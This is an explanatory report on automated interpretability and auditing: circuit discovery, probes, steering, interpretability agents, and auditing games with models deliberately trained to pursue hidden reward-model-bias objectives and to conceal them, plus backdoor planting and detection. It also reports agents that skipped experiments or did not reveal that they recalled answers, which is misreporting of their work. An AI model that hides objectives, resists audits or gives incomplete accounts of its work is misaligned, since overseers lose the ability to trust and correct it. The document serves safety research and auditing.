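# Automated search inside AI models: its use by auditors and by attackers

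## What it means to search inside a model, and who can do it

Automated search inside an AI model means going through its internal numbers by machine to find hidden behaviours, faults and mechanisms. Developers design a training procedure that sets the millions or billions of numbers controlling a neural network's behaviour, rather than writing the network line by line. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find out what those numbers compute. For years, researchers did this slowly and mostly by hand. Software can now do much of this work, and so can AI agents, which are language models that use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

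Auditors and attackers can both use automated search inside models. In the Microsoft study *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues report that an AI agent found the core idea for planting a hidden behaviour in a language model by itself, by editing the model's weights. Agents then built detectors for such edits, and these detectors caught most of the tampered models in the test.

### One small network

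At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

The *weights* are the numbers fixed by training that determine what the network computes. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers it produces while processing an input, so they differ from one piece of code to the next. In this network, one activation in an early layer is positive at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Each is a *feature*, a pattern in the activations that stands for something and affects what the model does. In a later layer, an attention head (a part that moves information between positions in the text) uses the first feature to find the opening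 mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching closing mark.

That mechanism is a *circuit*, a small part of a network that accounts for its behaviour on a given task. This one has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and each edge is a single non-zero weight. To check their circuits, Gao and colleagues froze everything outside them at its average value, and the models still did the tasks. Performance collapsed when they instead froze only the circuits' own nodes.

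A *gradient* measures how much an output would change if one input, activation or weight changed slightly. For example, a small increase in the quote-type activation should make the model more likely to produce a double quotation mark. Training uses gradients to adjust weights, while a searcher uses them to find which of these numbers affect the output without trying every possible change.

The example is tidy because its makers forced most weights to zero during training, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Circuits in ordinary "dense" models of similar quality were roughly 16 times larger. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense ones of comparable ability, so nobody is likely to build a frontier model this way. In dense models, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a feature may be spread over many neurons.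 Most of the field's tools are designed to deal with this overlap and spread.

### The main tools

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the activations. In the example, it could learn to identify, halfway through a string, which mark opened it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes probes on a model with a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is in the input. Simple probes separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly (over 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%). However, such a probe detects the trigger only once it appears in an input, and doesn't reveal what the trigger is. Probes can also pick up information that is in the activations but that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher can remove the probe's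 direction from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A flexible probe may also score well through its own capacity to fit patterns, so researchers train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network that splits a model's activations into many features. It is trained to rebuild each activation vector from the strengths of these features, with a penalty on the size of the strengths that keeps most of them at zero. People or language models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. According to Barez and colleagues, 10 to 50% of the features in a badly tuned autoencoder almost never activate. A feature with a clear label may also play no part in what the model does.

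The *logit lens* applies the model's final output step to the activations at an intermediate layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. Applied layer by layer, it can show a word entering the top twenty candidates halfway through the model and reaching first place at the end. But middle layers may not store information in the format the output step uses. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation will make more likely later on. It works best in the middle of a network, which in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 is between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth.

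*Steering* means changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its activations, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. The vector *v* is often the average activation on examples of one behaviour minus the average on examples of its opposite. Gao and colleagues linked a sparse model to an ordinary dense one, gave the dense model a double-quoted string, and pushed the quote-type feature towards "single". The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. Steering can therefore test whether a model uses a feature, which a probe alone cannot do. But vectors taken from one dataset often work less well on closely related tasks.

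*Activation oracles* are language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested theirs on models that steer a user towards guessing a secret word without ever saying it. They copied these models' activations into the oracle's prompt and asked for the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. The gap was much smaller on a second task, with hidden encoded instructions (59% against 52%), and on one of the three secret-keeping tasks a method that only reads outputs did better. Making an oracle takes little compute, about ten GPU-hours for an eight-billion-parameter model. It is less clear what its answers prove. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may simply reconstruct the surrounding text from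 the activations and answer from that.

The last tool, *model diffing*, compares two versions of a model. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after extra training, and the oracle could identify that the model had been trained on risky financial advice even though the prompt was innocuous. Diffing narrows the search a good deal, but it needs a trustworthy earlier version, which someone who has downloaded an unfamiliar model may not have. It also raises false alarms, because training can change how a model represents an old feature and make the feature look new.

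### The ladder of access

All of this requires someone to give the searcher access to the model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, matched auditing techniques to the access each one needs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed a similar scheme for outside evaluators. Together with the tools above, their lists suggest six increasing levels of access.

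| Rung | What it adds | Tools it opens | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Sending inputs and seeing replies | Test sets, manual attacks, trial-and-error search | Public users, most outside evaluators |
| Token probabilities | Seeing how likely each next token is | Finer capability estimates, better-guided input search | Users of some interfaces, some evaluators |
| Reading activations | Recording internal numbers during a run | Probes, sparse autoencoders, logit lens, oracles, diffing | Developers, holders of open weights, few evaluators |
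| Intervening on activations | Changing those numbers mid-run, usually with gradients | Steering, circuit discovery, gradient-guided input search | Developers, holders of open weights |
| Reading weights | Inspecting the fixed numbers themselves | Weight comparison, search without any input | Developers, holders of open weights |
| Editing weights | Changing the model permanently | Fine-tuning, repair, tampering | Developers, insiders with write access, holders of open weights |

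*Black-box access* means being able only to send inputs to a model and see its outputs. *White-box access* means being able to read, and sometimes change, a model's activations, gradients or weights. *Grey-box access* falls between the two. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning (further training on one's own data) in it, while Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a higher level of access. In practice, access doesn't always increase step by step. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface, so customers can change its weights without seeing them.

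Most third-party evaluators currently get only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and Charnock and colleagues report that they tend to get days rather than weeks. Two of them, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have reasons to limit access. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. Even token probabilities have let outsiders work out details of a model's architecture. Casper and colleagues propose a compromise they call "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters. This would let auditors use nearly every tool discussed here.

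An *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone can download, gives everyone the highest level of access, though usually without the training data or the developer's internal test results. Zeng and colleagues note that people often run a compressed, fine-tuned or merged copy from a public hub instead of the original release, and whoever made the copy could have tampered with it. Employees who can change a closed model's weights before release could do the same.

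### Three things to search

*Search over inputs* looks for a text that makes the model misbehave, and uses internal signals such as gradients to choose what to try next. Without such signals the searcher has to guess among far too many possible texts to cover. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors for this reason. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likens a backdoor to a conditional instruction the model has learned, which is to do what the attacker chose when a certain phrase appears. Most of the work of detecting a backdoor is then finding that phrase. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the company's scanner reconstructs such triggers. It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. But 13 is a small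 sample. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would make no errors on 13 clean models about a quarter of the time.

*Search over components* means looking for the parts of the network that do a given job. Its automated form is *circuit discovery*, a search for the components and connections that form a circuit. Gao and colleagues gave every node an on/off switch and used gradients to find a setting that kept the task working with as few nodes on as possible. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that one can search in either direction, starting from a component to find out what it does or from a concept such as "deception" to find components that correspond to it. An auditor who starts from the concept will find only what somebody thought to look for. Starting from the components avoids this but takes much more work,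 because the auditor has to break the network into parts, describe each part and test the descriptions.

*Search over the weights themselves* needs no input. This makes it attractive for finding a trigger nobody knows, since the weights that respond to the trigger are there even if nobody types it. How much it can reveal depends on how readable the weights are. The main components of the quote-closing circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of them in the circuit, and Gao and colleagues were optimistic that someone could trace it from the weights alone. For a circuit that counts nested brackets, the corresponding number was about 1,500, and they expected little progress without example inputs. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of single non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained,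 but that the same is not true of dense models, which are the ones people use. The most direct version of this search is *weight-space programming*, in which an AI agent reads and edits another network's weights without gradient training.

### What an agent adds

A fixed algorithm searches only for what its designer specified. Gao and colleagues' pruning method, for example, returns a small circuit for a task that a person has chosen. For each circuit the team interpreted, a person then spent about a working day removing leftover parts and checking what the nodes did.

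An *investigator agent* is an AI agent that examines a *target model* with a set of tools and reports what it finds. Barez and colleagues sketch an agent that suspects a model of hiding a gender bias. It trains a probe to see whether the model's activations carry information about gender, turns the probe's direction into a steering vector, and checks whether steering with it changes the model's answers. The agent chooses layers and positions in the text as it goes, and if the result is negative, it can try another hypothesis. An investigator agent may also experiment only on inputs and outputs, without using the model's internals.

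The agents' flexibility also introduces errors, such as reporting only the results that fit or repeating one mistake across thousands of features. Better tools don't necessarily make them better investigators. Barez and colleagues report that current white-box tools, including activation oracles, have not yet clearly improved such agents' performance.

### Dual use

A method is *dual-use* here if what it reveals or changes helps both people trying to make a model safe and people trying to exploit it. The bracket-counting circuit is a harmless example. Gao and colleagues found that the model estimates nesting depth by averaging over the text so far, and correctly predicted that it would fail on long lists. Similarly capable dense models failed in the same way. This finding would be as useful to someone who wanted the model to fail as to a developer looking for bugs. Barez and colleagues call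 interpretability techniques "inherently dual-use", since steering can induce harmful behaviour as easily as suppress it. They do not think this justifies restricting the research, because openness also lets independent people check the tools and find their faults.

That disagreement is hard to settle in general. It seems more useful to ask whom each advance helps more, and with what access to the model. This means comparing their *uplift*, which is how much better someone does with a tool or an access right than without it. An attacker may need only one weakness, while an auditor who wants to declare a model clean has to worry about all of them. But a developer's own auditors have an advantage with closed models, because they can read the weights and most attackers cannot. Open weights remove this advantage and also let any independent researcher examine the model. A new tool that requires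 weights therefore does not help an evaluator who has a week of black-box access, while anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can use the tool on it the same day.

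## Controlled tests of automated circuit discovery

Researchers can measure the accuracy of automated circuit discovery by running it on networks whose circuits people have already worked out by hand or deliberately built in.

### How the search works

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC, an algorithm that automates a procedure researchers had followed by hand. One test case comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. After the text "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with a number above 17, so something in the network must compare the two years.

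ACDC treats the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers (blocks that process each position in the text separately), and an edge runs from each node to every later node that takes its output as input. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges at this level of detail. The researcher also supplies a contrasting input, a similar text that doesn't call for the behaviour. Here it is a sentence whose first year ends in 01, so almost any ending for the second year is correct.

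The algorithm works backwards from the output. At each edge it replaces the signal with the one the edge carries on the contrasting input, runs the model again, and measures how far the predictions have moved. The measure is the KL divergence:

D(G‖H) = Σ G(y) ln [G(y) / H(y)]

G(y) is the probability that the full model gives to the next token y, and H(y) is the probability from the reduced graph, in which every dropped edge carries the contrasting signal. D is zero when the two agree. ACDC averages it over many prompts and drops an edge *e* for good if

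D(G‖H without *e*) − D(G‖H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher picks.

In this invented example, τ is 0.05 and the network has an input, two heads (A and B) and an output, joined by five edges. The full model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 and the only wrong answer 0.10. On the contrasting input, it gives each answer 0.50.

| Edge tested | Probability of the right answer without it | D without it | Increase in D | Result |
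|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0.60 | 0.226 | 0.226 | Keep |
| A → output | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.002 | Drop |
| A → B | 0.55 | 0.293 | 0.291 | Keep |
| Input → B | 0.85 | 0.011 | 0.009 | Drop |
| Input → A | 0.50 | 0.368 | 0.357 | Keep |

Each increase is measured from the graph that remains at that point, so the fourth is 0.011 − 0.002. The search leaves a chain from the input through A and B to the output, which still gives the right answer a probability of 0.85. With τ at 0.005, the edge from the input to B would have stayed. The method provides no way to determine which threshold is correct.

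### What ACDC recovered

On the year-comparison task, ACDC returned 68 edges. All of them belonged to the circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. But ACDC recovered only about a quarter of that circuit, which has 262 edges as Conmy and colleagues encoded it. The run also used a single threshold and a task-specific measure (the probability of later years minus that of earlier ones) instead of KL divergence. When the team varied the threshold and scored the results against the hand-found circuit, this measure scored 0.46 and KL divergence scored 0.85, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect search scores 1.

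Another task was to complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to". Earlier researchers had traced this by hand to 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Using KL divergence, ACDC took eight minutes on one GPU and returned nine heads, all among the 26. It missed the "negative" heads, which make the right answer less likely. In the invented network above, an edge whose removal raised the right answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.95 would add only 0.021 to D, so ACDC would drop it. With a much lower threshold, ACDC did find the negative heads, along with some that the earlier researchers had not listed.

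Those extra heads may be errors, or the hand analysis may have missed them. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that their answer keys are not fully reliable, so they also tested ACDC on tiny networks compiled from known programs, where the right circuit is certain. On a network that reverses lists, ACDC scored 0.20 with contrasting inputs and a perfect 1.00 when it replaced signals with zeros. On the three tasks from trained language models, using zeros did worse than using contrasting inputs when KL divergence was the measure. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which setting to trust.

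A circuit can also match a hand-found one without being *faithful*, which means reproducing the model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit carries uninformative signals. In a four-layer model completing Python documentation, ACDC found a 34-edge circuit that closely resembled the 37-edge one people had proposed. But on average, each circuit on its own scored a wrong variable name above the right one, which the full model did not. An ACDC circuit with 258 edges matched the full model's preference for the right name but was much harder to read.

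### A cheaper approximation, and its errors

ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge it tests, which is slow on a large network. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from gradients. If an edge carries the signal *e* on the original input and *e′* on the contrasting one, the estimated effect of the swap on an output measure L is

(*e′* − *e*) · ∂L/∂*e*

or the size of the change times the slope. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, computed this for every edge with two runs of the model and one backward pass for the gradients, and kept the edges with the largest scores. It beat ACDC at recovering hand-found circuits on two of three tasks.

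The estimates themselves were poor. On the documentation task, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and typically made an edge look about twice as important as it was. The formula assumes that the slope at the starting point stays the same all the way to *e′*, but the curve often flattens out. It also fails completely with KL divergence, which is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so every slope there is zero. Syed and colleagues recommend using the approximation to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a later version by Hanna and colleagues that integrates the gradients to make the circuits more faithful.

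Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the problem across 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components in each, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the full range of true effects. They found that most of it comes from how the later layers respond to the change, and hardly at all from the component itself. If δ is the change in an activation and M is the output score, the main part of the error is

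½ δᵀ(∇²M)δ

where ∇²M holds the second derivatives, which describe how the slope itself changes. One more backward pass is enough to compute this term and add it back.

The error can change which components are included in a circuit. In the name-completion task, attribution patching ranked one head 27th, although it ranks 7th by true effect, so a circuit limited to the top 20 heads would have left it out. The correction moved it up to 12th. For the same task on Llama-3.1-8B, a repeated form of the correction cut the error from 20% to under 4%, but for factual recall in that model, it cut the error only from 53% to 49%. Zhang and Wang did not test models with more than nine billion parameters, and they note that better estimates for single components don't establish that a circuit is complete.

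### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLP layers are large units, and a single one may do several unrelated jobs. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which draws the graph between features instead. The method relies on *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate an MLP layer, using a small number of active features to compute the layer's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to several later layers. Replacing the MLP layers with transcoders gives a *replacement model*.

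A replacement model only approximates the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains the usual remedy, which is to add back whatever the transcoders got wrong on one particular input. The attention patterns and normalisation factors are then held at the values they took on that input. The result behaves exactly like the original on that input and on no other, and it is linear, so the effect of one feature on another is a simple product. In the notation of *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026),

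A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source feature is and w(s→t) is the total weight of the paths from it to the target. The resulting *attribution graph* runs from the input tokens through the active features to the predicted word. Freezing the attention patterns avoids the curvature that spoils attribution patching, but it also means that the graph cannot show why the model attended to one word and not another.

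The added-back errors are a bigger worry, because they carry signals that no feature explains. The *replacement score* is the share of influence from input to output that passes only through features. The best design compared in *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) scored 0.617 over 100 prompts, so nearly 40% of the influence still passed through error terms. The same design scored 0.902 on *completeness*, a less strict measure that is applied to each node's inputs separately instead of to whole paths.

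People still do much of the work of interpreting the graphs. In the vision-language study, human experts derived the final circuit from the graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups related features automatically to reduce this work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for popular open-weight models, with the caveat that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce replications and extensions by researchers at five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

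### Agents that explain circuits

Once a search has produced a circuit, somebody has to work out what each part does. Two studies from 2026 gave this job to AI agents. Unlike agents that look for hidden behaviours or work on raw weights, these agents were given the circuit at the start.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested an agent on circuits from six published analyses, in models ranging from GPT-2 small to LLaMA-7B. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time. It could look at attention patterns, apply the logit lens, swap activations between inputs and write its own test prompts. In each round it proposed several hypotheses and designed experiments to distinguish between them. It made 6,382 tool calls in total, about 14 per component analysis. GPT-5 then matched the agent's explanations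 to the published ones.

The agent's explanations agreed fairly well with the experts'. So did those of a much simpler system, in which the same Claude model read a fixed set of results once and wrote its answer. The agent's extra experiments did not consistently improve the score.

Memory may be part of the explanation. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude directly about the name-completion circuit, it listed the heads and their roles without running anything. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. During the analysis, the agent never mentioned recognising the task, so nobody reading its reports would have known that it could recall the circuit. On another task, which involves tracking what is in which box, Claude could not recall the published result but could guess a very similar mechanism.

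To test how much the agent relied on its experiments, the team mixed the results with shuffled copies. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled share exceeded 70%, then fell sharply, so the agent did use the results. The steady accuracy below that level is harder to interpret, because it could come from memory or from a real signal that survived the noise.

The experts' labels were not always right either. The answer key listed one head as a "previous-token head", but the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time in a check on 150 ordinary texts. An agent that disagreed with this label would be marked wrong for a reasonable answer. Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a test that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the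 experts' grouping for name completion in GPT-2 small scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groupings averaged −0.28. For the box-tracking circuit, the largest of the six with 64 heads, the experts scored 0.17 and the agent −0.13. By this measure, the agent finds some real structure but does much worse than the experts it seemed to match.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) reduced the memory problem by using circuits that appear in no famous paper. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 small transformers with known functions, such as counting, sorting or flagging spam words. The networks began as short programs compiled into weights, and further training made the weights look more natural while keeping the circuits in place. They contain 163 labelled components, fewer than two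 per circuit on average. Given the circuit and some example inputs and outputs, an agent has to assign each component one of five role labels, describe what the component does, and work out the task of the whole network. The team's agent, HyVE, observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it by changing activations, with up to three attempts.

| Model running HyVE | Role labels correct | Description score (0 to 1) | Tasks identified | Tasks identified with the testing stage removed |
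|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 24% |

The role-label scores overstate the agents' ability. One label, "mapper", is correct for 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always chose it would score 44%. Qwen got two-thirds of the labels right even though its descriptions were mostly wrong. The last column shows a more troubling problem for using such agents as auditors. The three stronger models still identified most of the tasks without the testing stage, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the agent ran a proper experiment.

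Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code identified the task exactly as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model, but it ran a causal test in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

When agents did try to test their ideas, bad code often got in the way. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Newer models will probably make fewer coding mistakes, but it is less clear that they will stop skipping tests when they can guess the answer.

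The team also tried HyVE on a circuit in a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B. The circuit has ten components and adds three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini had written the best explanations on the benchmark, but here it often mistook a component whose output resembled the answer for one that caused it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the results show that good performance on purpose-built networks may not carry over to naturally trained ones.

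### From a narrow circuit to a model's safety

The tests with known answers cover comparing years, completing names, recalling facts, arithmetic and small programs. They do not cover refusing dangerous requests, deceiving a user or responding to a secret trigger, and the models tested have at most nine billion parameters. Whether the results are evidence about the safety of a large model depends on what a faithful circuit establishes.

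Automated circuit discovery establishes that certain components are enough to produce a behaviour on the prompts tested, with a given contrast and measure. It does not show that only those components can produce it. The Llama-3-8B circuit contains redundant paths and backup heads, so disabling one part may leave the behaviour intact. It also does not show that the components do the same job elsewhere, as the supposed previous-token head illustrates. An attribution graph is even narrower because it describes a single input.

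The main difficulty for an auditor is that every method here starts from prompts that already show the behaviour. If a developer has found a suspicious response, circuit discovery might help explain it. But an auditor looking for a backdoor with an unknown trigger has no such prompts, and can't tell from a faithful circuit for some other task whether the backdoor exists.

An attacker usually knows which behaviour to change, can write prompts that show it, and might need only part of the circuit. In theory this favours the attacker, at least with open weights. But someone who can edit the weights can also fine-tune the model without understanding any circuit, so the uplift from circuit discovery could be small, though none of these studies measured it.

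In their impact statement, Conmy and colleagues suggest that better interpretability could help people fix errors and control models in unfamiliar situations, but that bad actors could also use it to steer models towards harm. They tested neither possibility, and they add that ACDC, their circuit discovery method, "isn't mature enough" for cases where a model's exact behaviour matters to society. Three years later, Barez and colleagues still find it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss.

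The impact statement by Haklay and colleagues warns that flawed evaluations could make people overconfident in automated interpretability, and their own results show how that can happen. As a practical safeguard, Khan and colleagues propose keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to a human reviewer. Such a record would be the only sign that something was wrong with the four Claude Code answers that involved no experiment.

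## Auditing games: experiments with planted behaviours

Circuit discovery starts from a known behaviour, but an auditor often has to find out whether anything is wrong. An *auditing game* tests this kind of search. Researchers train a behaviour into a model, and auditors try to find it without being told what it is.

Researchers who plant a behaviour know what an audit should find. When an ordinary audit finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the model is clean or the auditors missed something. In a game, the organisers can check every report against what they planted. They can also give auditors different tools and compare the results, or include clean models and count how often auditors report faults in them. However, the scores only measure how well auditors find planted faults, which may be easier or harder to find than faults that arise by accident.

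### One hidden objective and four human teams

Most later studies build on a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model being audited exploited errors in *reward models*, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the model was first trained on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught it to act on these biases and to hide why. One of the biases was a severe penalty for admitting that such flaws might affect a model's behaviour, so secrecy was part of the objective.

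The documents attributed the biases to a fictitious study from the University of Oxford. Some biases were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, but others could cause harm, such as an aversion to advising users to see a doctor. The later training covered only 47 of the 52 biases (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The other five were held out as a check, because a model that also follows biases it has only read about has learned something more general than a list of habits. When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues replicated the experiment on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, they found that training on most of the biases also made the model follow the held-out ones more often.

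*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the original model found its hidden objective. Access to the training data seems to have mattered a good deal, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it as crucial to earlier successes on this task. The interpretability work also used that data, because its sparse autoencoder was trained on the synthetic documents.

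The model's outputs also leaked a little information. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2% of samples revealed something about reward-model biases. When they had it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% did. In the replication, both rates fell to almost zero after the model was trained not to confess, so how well these techniques work depends on how thoroughly the model was trained to resist them.

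Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. The teams also can't repeat the game with different tools once they know the answer, so it's hard to find out which tool affected the result.

### Agents as auditors

Researchers can have an AI agent play the same game from scratch as many times as they like. In July 2025 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave the target model from the Marks study to an investigator agent that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesise that the target recommended bottled water too often, then tested the hypothesis and confirmed it.

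Under what the team considered realistic conditions, a single run of the agent uncovered the hidden objective 13% of the time. The agent tended to stick with an early hypothesis. When the team ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings in an outer loop, the success rate rose to 42%. According to Boyer's (2025) reading-group notes, which share the original post's title, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, each run took three to eight hours and the pooling agent started from ten reports.

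If ten runs each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would find the answer about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). A pooled rate of 42% suggests that the outer agent often had a correct report but failed to pick it out, although the runs were probably not fully independent.

The team also tried the agent without some of its tools. Anthropic says that interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning, were key to winning. According to Boyer's notes, the agent seemed to need one or the other. This may be weaker evidence for searching inside the model than it appears. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target but failed with one trained on data that lacked the fake documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked partly as another way to search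 the training data, which outside auditors usually don't have.

Bricken and colleagues also developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so its success rates may be lower on other targets. Boyer reports that on Anthropic's production models, the investigator found harmful content generation, which an attacker would also want to find, but missed subtler behaviours such as blackmail.

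The project had two other agents. One wrote tests for a behaviour a researcher specified, and 88% of its runs produced a test that distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The other held hundreds of probing conversations and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the transcripts. These behaviours were simpler than the hidden objective. According to Boyer's notes, the researchers wrote them into the target's instructions, and the conversational agent sometimes discovered them through those instructions.

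Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the hidden-objective game in May 2026. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the Marks paper, which avoids the memory problem that Haklay and colleagues found in circuit studies. They also added a new tool, the *natural language autoencoder*. One copy of the target model turns an activation *h* into a short description *z*, and a second copy tries to rebuild *h* from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

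‖*h* − R(*z*)‖²

where R(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. Leaving out important information makes the rebuilt activation worse, so the descriptions become more informative even though nobody labels the activations.

Agents with this tool found the objective without access to any training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the tool's descriptions across the reply, some of which described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text did not reliably help in any setting.

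The conditions were favourable, however, because earlier work had already located the concept of reward-model bias at a layer near the middle of the network, and the researchers placed the tool there. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read. The descriptions also contain many false details, so the team recommends trusting recurring themes over single claims.

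Agents that could search all the training data did worse than agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the fake documents. The agents with all the data assumed that the fault came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

### AuditBench

A game with a single target cannot show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, all fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts. One model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, and another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

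The team planted each behaviour in two ways:

- *Transcript distillation* trains the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- *Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains it on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model of the same name showed the behaviour. The model reads about the behaviour instead of copying examples of it.

Many of the models then confessed when asked. In their March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues report that transcript-trained models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and document-trained models on 51%. The team therefore trained the models not to confess, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning showed them answers with the confession edited out. KTO, the second method, also showed them the original confessions as examples to avoid, and it cut the rates to about 1% and 2%. Combining 14 behaviours,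 two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gives the 56 models.

The investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and set its instructions. In 12 of the 13 settings, it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name up to ten candidate behaviours, and it succeeded if another model judged that any of them matched the planted one. The team ran each setting 16 times on every target, for a total of 11,648 runs.

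Three of the tools sample from the target in unusual ways. *Prefilling* lets the agent write the first words of the target's reply. *User persona sampling* has the target write the user's message, and *text completion* has it continue raw text with no chat format. In the automated versions of these tools, a second model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them and returns the results. Petri, an open-source auditing agent, holds its own conversations with the target, and the investigator can read summaries of them.

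| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion, run by the agent itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Automated user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
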